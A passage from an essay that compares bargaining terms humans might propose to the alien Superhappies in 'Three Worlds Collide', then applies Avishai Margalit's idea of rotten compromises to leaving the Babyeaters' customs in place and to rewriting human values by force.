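| Superhappies keep their own values | Only if humans concede less in return | Not answered | Not answered | Answered for Superhappies only | Humans may concede less |
| Superhappies as go-betweens | Answered for infant-eating only | Not answered | Not answered | Only if later deals exclude it too | They compensate the Babyeaters alone |
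| Delay | Not answered | Partly, since there is time to ask people | Answered | Not answered | Pain lasts longer |
| Trial that lapses unless renewed | Partly, since mistakes can end | Answered at renewal | Partly answered | Partly answered | They must restore pain |
| List of excluded values | Answered for values on the list | Not answered | Not answered | Answered for values on the list | Less to bargain over |
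| Test against original values | Answered by those values | Not answered | Not answered | Answered | Later deals may fail |

Humans could ask that adults choose for themselves whether to give up pain, that humans eat no infants, and that both sides test later deals against the original human values. Together, these terms would answer most of the objections. The Superhappies would have to tolerate the pain of anyone who chose to keep it. Since they can impose their own terms, they would accept these only if they cared about human consent or found the arguments convincing.

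### Agreements that nobody should make

Some agreements may be wrong however carefully the parties draft them. Margalit calls an agreement a rotten compromise if it establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. He defines cruelty as willfully causing pain and distress, and humiliation as treating humans as if they were not human. The victims usually have no part in the negotiations. His main example is the United States Constitution, which accepted slavery to secure the union of the states.

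Margalit says people should avoid rotten compromises "come what may", but admits that this is an overstatement and that they may accept one if it is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. He also allows a compromise to postpone justice, but for no longer than a generation. Parents may choose to sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, he writes in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), but nobody may impose that sacrifice on them. The US Constitution protected the import of slaves for about twenty years, until 1808, and promised no end to slavery itself. A review in Commonweal found Margalit's thesis less simple than it sounds, partly because he treats some inhuman regimes as worse than others and thinks compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler.

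Margalit was writing about humans, but if his rule also protects aliens, it forbids a pact that leaves the Babyeaters to their customs indefinitely, because the pact would maintain a cruel practice and the children would have no say in it. His limit on delay would also rule out waiting a century for the Babyeaters to change their minds. The limit would be less strict about ordinary human pain, since most parents don't hurt their children on purpose. Humans could therefore reasonably ask for a longer delay than the Babyeaters could.

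The Superhappy offer itself is harder to call rotten. The infants would never become aware, and the Superhappies would treat the altered humans kindly. The Superhappies also rewrite themselves, and they offer compensation because they take other species' wishes seriously. This weighs against the argument that rewriting people by force treats them as things and so humiliates them in Margalit's sense. Margalit recognizes that serious political compromises sometimes put the parties' identities at stake, and he does not say that this alone makes a compromise rotten.

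He also says that a settlement imposed on two parties can count as a compromise if both willingly accept it afterwards. That is reasonable for a border, because people can dislike the border they have. It doesn't work for a change of values that guarantees the parties will accept it.

Margalit's rule does cover some changes of value. Suppose slaves and their owners agreed that the slaves would take a pill that made them love being slaves. The owners would still be treating human beings as property. Because Margalit defines humiliation by how people are treated rather than by how they feel, the slaves' contentment would not make the agreement acceptable. But if the Superhappies removed human sympathy and went on treating people well, nobody would have a reason under his rule to stop them.
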